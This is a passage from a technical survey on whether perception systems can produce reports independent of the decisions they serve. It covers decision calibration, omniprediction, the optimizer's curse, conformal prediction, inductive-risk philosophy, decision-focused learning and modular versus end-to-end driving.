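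If the class of loss functions includes all of them, with any number of actions, decision calibration is the same as full calibration. If it includes only those with at most K actions, the data needed grow as a polynomial in K, the number of outcomes and the precision required. Limiting the number of actions reduces the data needed because a rule with K actions divides all possible reports into K regions, one for each action, and only the average error of the reports within a region can cause an error in the predicted loss. The recalibration algorithm searches for the division with the largest average errors, shifts the reports in each region to remove those errors, and repeats until no division has large average errors.

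In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss predicted from the reports, and recalibration nearly closed the gap. Zhao and colleagues also tried 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. The gap between predicted and true loss shrank within about five rounds, but the decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain in these experiments was more accurate predictions of loss. Recalibration also helped on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 1,000 categories, though less.

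The guarantee holds on average over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot promise any single patient a low expected loss. The guarantee also covers only decision rules that depend on the report alone. A doctor who also knows the patient's age may find that the reports are too high for the young and too low for the old, although they are right on average.

Choosing a score for predictions of a single yes-or-no event also means choosing which decisions to serve. Flores and colleagues prove that the Brier score equals the expected regret (the loss compared with perfect decisions) averaged evenly over all decision thresholds from 0 to 1. For a car that brakes at a probability of 0.001, the score therefore mostly reflects decisions the car will never face. Their alternative averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5 to 20 per cent for a biopsy. To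 use it, the predictor's developers need a range for the relative harm of false alarms and misses, but not an exact figure.

### One predictor for many losses

Omniprediction comes closest to turning the promise of separation into a theorem. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, start from a class L of loss functions and a class C of rules that map inputs straight to actions. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a simple function k that turns reports into actions such that

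expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ expected loss of the best rule in C for ℓ + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, and k is essentially the function a decision system would use if the reports were true probabilities. It can be chosen after training, without more data, and the result is nearly as good as the best rule in C for that loss, though a rule outside C may do better.

Ordinary training does not produce such a report. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The single prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, 0.54, while the one that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, about 0.83. Neither number can be calculated from the other, so a system trained on one of these losses discards information needed to minimize the other.

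Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated overall and within every group in a large collection. For a pedestrian detector, the groups might include night scenes, wet roads and children. They prove that a predictor multicalibrated with respect to C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses (those whose graphs never bend downwards) that meet a mild smoothness condition, and that this can fail for non-convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses and needs only calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the reports are right on average within each group. For this theorem, the groups must fit the losses. In Noarov and Roth's version, in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), the multiaccuracy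 tests are built from both the losses and the competing rules. A predictor's developers therefore need to know which class a decision system's loss comes from, but not the specific loss.

Recent work has mostly reduced the amount of data required. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so developers who want only omniprediction waste data if they get it through multicalibration. The general methods that needed the least data produced randomized predictors, so two identical images could receive different reports. Suppose one kind of scene never contains a pedestrian and another, equally common, always does. A predictor that reports 1/3 for the empty scene two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the other scene, is perfectly calibrated. If engineers fix its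 random choices in advance, so that each scene always gets the same report, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth found a way to remove the randomness without needing substantially more data.

| Guarantee, without randomized reports | Earlier data requirement | Noarov and Roth | Change for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻³ | from 10¹² to 10⁶ examples |
| Omniprediction | d/ε⁴ + ε⁻¹⁰ | d/ε² | from at least 10²⁰ to 10⁴ × d examples |

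These figures are for a single yes-or-no event and leave out constants and logarithms, and d measures how complex the losses and competing rules are. For k possible outcomes, the bound in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) is on the order of k(1/ε)^(k+1) examples. If two pedestrians may each step out, there are four possible outcomes, and the bound is about 400,000 examples at ε = 0.1. With thirty pedestrians there are over a billion outcomes, which makes a guarantee of this kind impractical for the whole street.

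For such scenes, limiting what the report may be used for is more realistic. *Safe Probability* (2016) treats a probability distribution as a tool that can be safe for some predictions and terrible for others, and argues that the bad predictions do no harm as long as nobody relies on them. A report of two separate 10 per cent chances could therefore be marked as valid for each pedestrian alone but not for the pair.

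### The safest-looking route

The number of options the planner compares also matters. Suppose it compares 20 routes, each with a true accident risk of 1 per cent. The risk estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.44 per cent, because the lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations below zero. The route's true risk is still 1 per cent. If the car may set off only when the estimated risk is below 0.5 per cent, any given route would wrongly pass about 5 per cent of the time, but at least one of the 20 would pass about 62 per cent of the time.

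Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof, which for risks runs as follows. The chosen route has the lowest estimate, so its estimate is no higher than the one for the truly safest route. The safest route's estimate is right on average, and the chosen route cannot be safer than the safest one. So the chosen route's estimate is, on average, no higher than its true risk, and usually lower.

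The effect grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options to 1.54 with ten. It shrinks if the errors are shared, as when fog raises every estimate alike, or if some options are clearly better than others. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, a planner choosing among three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper had printed 0.22.

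The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that a choice can be good even when the estimate of its outcome is bad. That is true of the 20 routes, which are all alike. But if some estimates are much noisier than others, the planner will tend to pick a route because little is known about it.

Calibration, as opposed to mere lack of bias, would prevent this. The route estimates are unbiased because, for a route with a given true risk, they are right on average. They are not calibrated, because 1 per cent of the trips on routes estimated at 0.44 per cent end in an accident. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule. When the true risks and the errors are both normally distributed, this gives

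adjusted risk = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

where m is the average risk of such routes, τ is the standard deviation of their true risks, and σ is that of the error in this estimate. Let m be 1 per cent and τ be 0.3 points, and take two routes that are both estimated at 0.5 per cent. If σ is 0.1 for one and 0.6 for the other, the adjusted risks are 0.55 and 0.9 per cent. A report for a planner should therefore state how noisy each estimate is, or contain estimates that are already adjusted. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions for this calculation are supposed to come from, and for an unfamiliar kind of route there may be no good answer.

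### Searching beyond the familiar

A planner that invents its own options can end up in such unfamiliar territory. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what the camera will see after a series of actions. The planner tries thousands of action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final image is closest to the goal. The researchers measured how well this closeness score separated successes from failures on a set of robot-arm tasks, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The area was 0.94 when they computed the score from the real final image and 0.54 when they computed it from the model's predicted image. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model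 chose among the demonstrations.

More search can sometimes help. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures and found that in 17 of them the model rated a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, but the planner had never tried that solution. They attribute the difference between helpful and harmful search to the size of the model's prediction errors, which are small near the training data and grow with distance from it. Where the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, the top-ranked plan is usually the one the model overrates most.

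Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested a scorer trained on human judgements of which of two robot clips was better. They planned with the true simulator, so that any failure would come from the scorer. In a drawer-opening task, one author's 300 labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs where he picked a better clip. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with harder search, although the simple imitation policy that the search started from had succeeded every time. Across their tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76 per cent, while the scorers' accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. Testing a scorer separately from the search did not reveal the problem, because the held-out clips were not the plans that the search would find.

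They also prove that if the scorer's errors vary across the candidate plans with standard deviation σ, the predicted gain from a search can be wrong by up to σ × s, where s measures how far the planner moves away from treating all candidates equally. When the planner picks the single best of 256 plans, s is about 16. Once σ reaches the spread of the scores, no amount of search can guarantee a gain. Their most cautious fix is to estimate σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and limit the search accordingly. This kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitation policy's return on two tasks, but it cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

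Other experiments disagree about how much extra search adds to the error. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), 90 steps of optimization nearly doubled the gap between predicted and real results, from 8.6 to 16.7, but barely improved the real results. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that its planners all overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon, and found no sign that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did. All these studies measure scores or predicted returns in simulation, not stated probabilities. Still, a system that can't rank unfamiliar plans correctly is unlikely to state their risks accurately.

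### Sets instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent, regardless of how good the model is. Engineers take n held-out examples and score how badly the model's output fits the true answer in each. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as a cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

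The proof requires the new example to be exchangeable with the n held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. The true answer's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the cut-off at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are large.

A prediction set still gives less information than a probability. With 90 per cent coverage, the set for the shape between the vans might contain only "bin" even when the chance of a pedestrian is 0.02, which is high enough to justify braking. Higher coverage would bring "pedestrian" back into the set, but choosing the coverage requires judging how bad a miss would be, which is the decision system's job. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that prediction sets add nothing for a decision-maker who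 already knows the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all inputs. For example, coverage would average 90 per cent if the sets contained the truth in 95 per cent of ordinary scenes, which make up nine-tenths of the held-out data, and in 45 per cent of unusual ones. If the planner then started choosing back streets more often, and half of its scenes became unusual, coverage would drop to 70 per cent even though the perception system had not changed.

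The planner's choice of path can make the sets less reliable than a change of streets would. Suppose 20 possible paths are all blocked, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being given a set that wrongly contains only "clear". A planner looking for a clear path will find one wrongly marked clear about 88 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent guarantee held for every set, but the planner picked the path because of the error. Engineers could collect new held-out examples from the paths the planner chooses, which would better resemble the cases that matter. But the new examples would change the cut-off and therefore the sets, and the planner would then choose different paths.

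## Can a perception system be built without knowing what its reports are for?

Developers of an omnipredictor need to know which class of losses it will serve, and an engineer who sets the coverage of a conformal prediction set needs to know how bad a miss would be. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether scientists are in a similar position, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to building perception systems.

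### A vaccine for monkeys or for children

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Their job, he said, includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough, and how probable it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of ball bearings is sound.

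Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance depends on values but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free from active virus, but the hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine. The same probability may be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children.

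Suppose that withholding a good batch causes a loss of 1 in both cases, while using a bad one causes a loss of 20 for monkeys and 10,000 for children. By the threshold rule, a vet should use the batch if the probability that it is good is at least 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A doctor should use it only if the probability is at least 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99 per cent. At 99 per cent, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not, so "accepted" would mislead the doctor and "rejected" would mislead the vet. Jeffrey pointed out that applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. The scientist can either make a separate decision for each user or give them all the probability and let them choose. A scientific law bears on countless decisions, so there could be no single figure for the harm of wrongly accepting it.

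Harrell's case against labels essentially applies this argument to classifiers. A perception system that outputs labels accepts hypotheses, as Rudner said scientists do, instead of reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and would be hard to put into practice even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation. Machine learning has made the proposal much easier to put into practice, because a trained network can compute a probability for every image, though that probability still depends on choices the network's builders made.

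### Is a probability also something to accept?

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Accepting that hypothesis also requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks his answer leads to a regress, in which every probability needs a further probability until someone simply accepts a hypothesis. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* considers such a regress unlikely. It argues that Rudner and Douglas have failed to refute Jeffrey's view, though it does not defend that view.

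For a single decision, at least, the layers of probability collapse into one. Suppose a detector outputs a low score for the shape between the vans. Its engineers are 90 per cent confident that this score means a 0.001 chance of a pedestrian, but they allow a 10 per cent chance that the detector has a fault and the true figure is 0.011. The probability that matters for braking is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002

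Doubts about the 90 per cent figure would average out in the same way. The layers of doubt still matter for judging how useful a second look would be, and for events that repeat, as in the example of the coin that might always land tails.

However, the averaging has to start from some list of possible faults, and the engineers must at some point stop testing and release the system. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the scenes it reports as clear contain a pedestrian, they need to check about 3,000 such scenes and find nobody in any of them. For one in 100, about 300 scenes are enough. Whether to stop at 300 or go on to 3,000 depends on how bad a miss would be. So Rudner's rejoinder holds for the decision to rely on the network, but not for an individual report, which the network can compute without anyone accepting anything.

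### Accepting a hypothesis without acting on it

Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey, in an exchange that Audi (1982) reviews in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Levi argued in 1960 that a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical objective, so acceptance need not depend on the harm a wrong action would cause. He thought scientists do accept hypotheses, but that the minimum probability for doing so need not depend on their own preferences or the interests they serve. Audi illustrates the distinction with Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic and plan further tests, yet oppose putting it into general use. The scientist can judge whether the evidence supports the hypothesis separately from whether it is reasonable to stake lives on it, and a standard adopted in advance, such as a probability of 0.99, could be enough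 to settle whether to accept it.

In a car, this would mean that a mapping program could label the shape between the vans a bin once the probability passed 0.99, while the braking rule kept using the probability itself. The label would do no harm because it wouldn't affect braking or acceleration. But Levi's distinction only helps if the engineers keep the accepted label out of driving decisions. If a detector deletes every object with a probability below 0.5 before the planner receives the scene, leaving the pedestrian out of the report is in effect a decision to drive on.

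A set of hypotheses can also be improbable even when each one is probable enough to accept. Audi mentions the lottery paradox: in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who accepts every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.999 must accept that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. A perception system could likewise label each of 1,000 patches of road "clear" at a probability of 0.999. If the patches are independent, the chance that the whole road is clear is only about 37 per cent. Even a purely scientific standard of acceptance can therefore produce a set of labels that is unsafe to rely on when driving.

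### Choices that come before the probability

Douglas's other argument is harder for an engineer to answer. She argues that values enter science well before anyone accepts a hypothesis or assigns it a probability. Her example, which *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes, is research on whether dioxins cause liver cancer in rats. Researchers compare cancer rates in rats given dioxin and rats not given it. Choosing a lower significance level means fewer false alarms, which lead to needlessly strict rules for industry, but more misses, which leave the public exposed. Before the researchers can compare rates, pathologists must judge whether each tissue sample contains a malignant lesion, and some samples are borderline. The researchers must also decide whether to assume that dioxin is harmless below some dose.

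Suppose that 20 of 100 samples are clearly malignant and 10 are borderline. A classifier trained on pathologists' labels will report an average probability of malignancy of 20 per cent if the pathologists call the borderline samples benign, and 30 per cent if they call them malignant. Either classifier can be perfectly calibrated against its own labels. A proper scoring rule can't correct this difference, because it only rewards accurate predictions of what the pathologists wrote down.

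*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies that the risks from these early stages add up to the total risk of the final hypothesis, and that scientists can put bounds on them. They can count every borderline sample as benign and then count every one as malignant, which here gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent. That range is enough for someone whose threshold for acting is 10 or 50 per cent, but not for someone whose threshold is 25. Engineers can do something similar by keeping each annotator's judgement. If two out of five annotators see a pedestrian in a blurred shape, the training label can be 0.4 instead of yes or no. But 0.4 is the share of annotators who saw a pedestrian, which may differ from the share of such shapes that are pedestrians.

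Bounds do not help when the label set lacks a distinction. If the annotators label both adults and children "pedestrian", even a perfectly calibrated probability will not let the decision system slow down more for a child who might run into the road. Anyone who wanted the car to do that would have had to say so before the annotators started work. No label set contains every distinction that might be useful, so choosing one involves guessing which decisions people will base on it.

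Choosing the training data raises the same problem. With money for 10,000 more images, engineers could photograph city streets at dusk or motorways at noon, and the detector would probably improve most on whichever they chose. Collecting scenes in proportion to how often cars meet them wouldn't be neutral either, because it would give an error on an empty motorway the same weight as an error outside a school.

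A weaker version of Jeffrey's proposal is still defensible. The builders of a perception system can leave the final trade-off between false alarms and misses to someone else, but they must still choose which questions the system will answer and where it will be most accurate.

### Where a limited model puts its errors

Training with a proper scoring rule as the loss avoids such choices if the model is flexible enough to report the true probability for every input and has enough data to learn it. But if the model is too limited to be right on every input, the training loss determines where it is wrong.

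A delivery van can take a main road, where the journey time depends on traffic, or a side road, which always takes 10 minutes. Light, medium and heavy traffic are equally common. Suppose the predictor can only fit a straight line to the main road's journey times across the three levels of traffic, although the true times do not lie on one.

| Traffic | True time on the main road | Line with the smallest squared error | Line fitted to the choice of road |
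|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Medium | 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Heavy | 25 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The usual method, called predict-then-optimize, is to fit the most accurate line and then choose as if its predictions were true. This method sends the van down the side road in medium traffic, which wastes a minute. The other line is much less accurate, with a total squared error of 137 compared with 37.5, but it leads to the right road every time.

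Elmachtoub and Grigas, in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training predictors on the cost of the resulting decisions:

decision loss = true cost of the action chosen from the prediction − true cost of the best action

This is an early and influential form of decision-focused learning. The decision loss is hard to minimize directly because most small changes to a prediction don't affect it. Lowering the prediction for medium traffic from 14 to 11 minutes doesn't change the loss, while lowering it from 10.1 to 9.9 removes the loss entirely. Training methods that follow the slope of the loss therefore don't work, because the slope is usually zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the decision loss with a convex function that is never below it and that standard methods can minimize.

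A predictor fitted to one decision can do badly when someone uses it for another. If roadworks lengthen the side road to 15 minutes, the most accurate line leads to the right choice at every level of traffic, but the line fitted to the old choice sends the van onto the main road in heavy traffic, where the journey takes 25 minutes. This loses ten minutes, whereas the same line saved one minute on the original decision. If the predictor could draw a curve through all three points, one set of predictions would serve both decisions.

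### When estimating first works better

Training a model directly on the loss from a decision, called integrated training, doesn't always give the best results even for that decision. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the model can represent the truth and there are enough data, estimating first and then optimizing gives smaller regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best possible decision. For any given size of regret, estimating first is no more likely to exceed it than integrated training is. When the model can't represent the truth, integrated training does better.

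A simple example shows why. A car must choose how far to stay behind a lorry. The distance it will need follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ. Each metre too few is 99 times as bad as each metre too many, so the best choice is the distance that proves too short 1 per cent of the time, which is the mean plus 2.33σ.

An engineer who estimates first averages n recorded distances and adds 2.33σ. The result has an error variance of σ²/n. With integrated training, the engineer instead finds the distance that would have given the smallest total loss on the same records, which is roughly the distance that only 1 per cent of them exceed. This distance depends on a few extreme records, and its variance is about 13.9σ²/n. The integrated method would therefore need about fourteen times as many records to be equally precise.

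But suppose the engineer assumes a bell curve when the distances actually follow a shifted exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. However many records the engineer collects, estimating first still gives the mean plus 2.33σ, which is now too short 3.6 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The integrated method doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so with enough records it converges on the right distance. With few records and a curve that is only slightly wrong, either method could do better.

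Engineers rarely know which case they are in. A large neural network can represent many functions, which favours estimating first, but a network small enough to run in a car may not be able to represent the truth about every street. The theory also covers only the decision the engineer trained for, which is another reason to estimate first if other people will use the same report for other decisions.

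### Training perception on risk

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, tested how much a perception system can gain from information about the decisions it serves. They took the controller as given and calculated a risk function, which estimates how much harm follows if perception makes a particular error in a particular situation and later errors follow a typical pattern. To be cautious about that pattern, the designer can average over only the worst outcomes. They then used the risk function in two ways:

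training loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk of the error

data weight of a situation = risk with the worst error − risk with no error

The constant λ sets how much risk counts. The data weight sets how often a situation appears in the training set. It is high where a correct report would still prevent a crash and low where a crash would happen whatever the perception system reports.

In one test, a controller had to keep a simulated pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans to the right, overestimating the lean does little harm, because the controller still pushes in the correct direction. Underestimating it by the same amount can make the pendulum look upright, so the controller does nothing. Ordinary squared error penalizes both errors equally. With 10,000 noisy training images, adding risk to the loss raised the average time before failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a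 possible 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500, which every trial reached.

The larger test involved detecting other aircraft with a camera. Corso and colleagues trained three detectors by each method and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. Compared with ordinary training, risk-driven data alone reduced near collisions by 33 per cent, the risk term alone reduced them only slightly, and both together reduced them by 37 per cent.

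The two methods have different effects on what a report means. In the aircraft test, the risk term pushes the detector to be more confident wherever missing an aircraft would be dangerous. For simplicity, take the Brier penalty as the ordinary loss and let Δ be the extra risk from missing an aircraft that is really there. If the true probability of an aircraft is p and the detector reports q, the expected loss is

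(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + λ × p × (1 − q) × Δ

plus a term that does not depend on q. The loss is smallest at q = p × (1 + λΔ/2), as long as that is no more than 1. If λΔ is 2, the best report is twice the true probability. A decision system that receives 0.04 can't tell whether it means a 4 per cent chance of an aircraft in a harmless position or a 2 per cent chance in a dangerous one. If the decision system then applies its own costs, it counts the danger twice.

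Choosing more training images from dangerous situations need not have this effect. As long as the engineers keep the right proportion of images with and without aircraft in each kind of situation, the true probability is still the best report for every image. The detector just gets more training where accuracy matters most. This method also produced most of the improvement in the aircraft test. That suggests engineers can use information about the decision to direct their effort without making the report depend on how bad each mistake would be, although one simulated task is weak evidence for a general rule.

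Both methods tie the perception system to one controller, because the risk of an error depends on how the controller responds to it. An engineer who replaces the controller has to recalculate the risk function and may have to retrain the detector. Corso and colleagues also stress that their methods do not guarantee safety.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

If passing everything through a defined report loses important information, end-to-end systems should drive better than modular ones. Researchers have compared the two many times, but the systems usually also differ in developer, training data and size.

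Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze the perception parts of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. The frozen parts track objects, map the road and forecast movements before the planner picks a path. Look tested each planner in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars. HUGSIM's score, from 0 to 100, combines progress along the route with measures of safety and comfort.

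Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, six of them by more than two standard errors, and the best reached 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so perception did not make those crashes unavoidable. The best textbook planner hit stationary cars in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner, but it did no better against cars that steered straight at the vehicle.

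The textbook planners received only a conventional report of detected objects, forecasts and road areas, while UniAD's planner could also use the richer features inside the network. The extra information evidently did not make up for weaker planning. But UniAD's developers trained its perception as part of a complete driving system, so the experiment does not test perception trained without regard to driving. And WA-JEPA, a learned model with its own perception, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the textbook planners.

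Look also found textbook planners competitive on nuPlan, a benchmark that gives planners perfect information about the surrounding objects. However, *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners scored lower when the simulated traffic reacted more realistically. Some of their earlier success may have come from simulated drivers that behaved too simply.

*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, using a simulated miniature racing car. In its modular design, a neural network adjusts the cost weights of a controller, which plans a few steps ahead to stay on the track and avoid any obstacles. In the other design, a network outputs torque and steering directly. Both designs had the same inputs, training data and number of passes through the data, and the direct network was larger. On 100 random arrangements of obstacles, the modular design avoided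 every obstacle in 99 and stopped safely in the other, while the direct network crashed in 89.

This is strong evidence for using an explicit planner that enforces limits, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence about perception, since both designs started from the same processed track data and neither learned to read images. The designs also had different training targets. The direct network learned to copy only an expert controller's next command, while the modular design learned from the first few steps of the expert's planned path.

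The amount of training data can reverse the ranking of end-to-end and modular systems. In *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025), an end-to-end parking system succeeded in 74.7 per cent of attempts with its developers' original training, compared with 59.1 per cent for a modular system. When the researchers retrained the end-to-end system on just 820 demonstrations for half as long, its success rate fell to 17.6 per cent. Speed can also affect performance. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) found that a modular planner in simulated drone flights succeeded almost every time at 3 metres per second but deteriorated at high speed. The paper attributes this to the time each planning cycle takes, which is a different problem from a report that leaves out important information.

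Public rankings are even harder to interpret. *ETA* (2025) notes that modular and hybrid entries trailed end-to-end ones on the second version of the leaderboard for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. But the entries were few and all scored very low, and *ETA* also warns that some later comparisons are unfair because researchers changed the training data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared four end-to-end autopilots with four modular ones in critical situations where a safe manoeuvre was always possible, so any collision was the autopilot's fault. Both groups had accidents and broke traffic rules.

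| Comparison | What was equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Look | perception, scenarios and the controller that follows the path | hand-written or learned planner, and therefore planner size and training |
| Trisovic and colleagues | inputs, training data and number of passes | larger network for the end-to-end design, different training targets |
| *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* | the parking task | amount of training data and design of the whole system |
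| Li and colleagues | the method of generating critical situations | developers, training data and size |

A direct test would train the same perception network twice on the same driving data and pass its reports to the same planner. The first training would score only the accuracy of the reports, and the second would also score the quality of the driving. The pendulum experiment of Corso and colleagues comes closest to this test because it changed only the loss, but controlling a pendulum is very different from driving in a city. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, also finds a lack of direct comparisons and of standard benchmarks for making them fairly.

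According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), conventional modular systems are still the most widely deployed, but designs that combine the two approaches by training separate modules together are emerging in industry. Engineers can still read the reports in such a design, but they would need to check the calibration again after each round of joint training, because a loss that includes driving quality can move a report from 0.02 to 0.04 even when the camera image is the same.

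## Does the separation make a system easier to check and guard?

Engineers may prefer a modular system even if an end-to-end one drives just as well, because its perception system produces a defined report that they can check. They can test perception on its own, set a limit on the errors in its reports, and try to prove that the decision system stays safe within that limit. They can also add a guard component that can veto or replace an action proposed by another component.

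### From an error bound to a proof

Take the car that wanders about its lane. Suppose that each steering correction removes half of the offset that the camera reports, that the report is wrong by at most E metres, and that wind moves the car by at most 0.2 metres between corrections. The car is unsafe if it is more than 1 metre from the centre. If its offset is now x, then

largest possible next offset = 0.5 × |x| + 0.5 × E + 0.2

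If E, the limit on the perception error, is 0.3 metres, a car within 0.7 metres of the centre will still be within 0.7 metres after the next correction, because 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.7. The same is true of every later correction, so the car never becomes unsafe. The argument works for any E up to 0.6. The perception team can therefore test the network on recorded images to check that its error is no more than 0.6 metres, and the control team needs to know nothing else about the network.

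This proof is weaker than the separation principle because it guarantees safety but not the best possible performance. However, it holds for any pattern of errors within the bound. This matters because, as *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out, a learned network's errors can be heavily biased and can depend on the car's state, whereas textbooks usually treat sensor noise as independent from one reading to the next.

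One bound for all states is often unrealistic. A network that learned from images taken near the centre of the lane will probably do worse near the edge. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, therefore let the bound grow with the distance from the nearest training example:

error ≤ error at that example + S × distance from it

The slope S is estimated by sampling densely around each training example and taking the steepest increase in error. With ten steps per state variable, this takes 100 samples around each example for two variables and a million for six.

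In the lane example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 + S × |x|. The earlier formula then shows that a car starting within 0.5/(1 − S) metres of the centre stays within that distance. For S = 0.4 the distance is 0.83 metres, which is safe. For S = 0.6 it is 1.25 metres, so the proof fails. For S = 1 or more there is no limit, because a larger offset allows larger errors, which allow a still larger offset. Dean and colleagues design the controller so that this feedback dies out, which keeps the system near the states where its perception works. The control team therefore needs to know where the network's training images came from as well as how large its errors are.

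### Perception contracts

A perception contract puts such a bound into a general form. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted reports. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every relevant state, and in all the weather and lighting under consideration, the actual report lies in M(x).
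- Correctness: the system stays safe whichever reports from M(x) the controller receives.

Wide sets make conformance easy and correctness hard, and narrow sets do the opposite.

Conformance has to hold in every state that the system reaches, but those states depend partly on how the controller responds to the reports. Li and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting with a crude outer region. In the lane example, engineers can measure the camera's errors everywhere within 1 metre of the centre and then prove that the car never goes beyond 0.83 metres. The result holds only for that controller. If another team installs one that cuts across the inside of bends, the car will reach positions where nobody has measured the errors, and the contract will no longer cover the perception system, even though that system has not changed.

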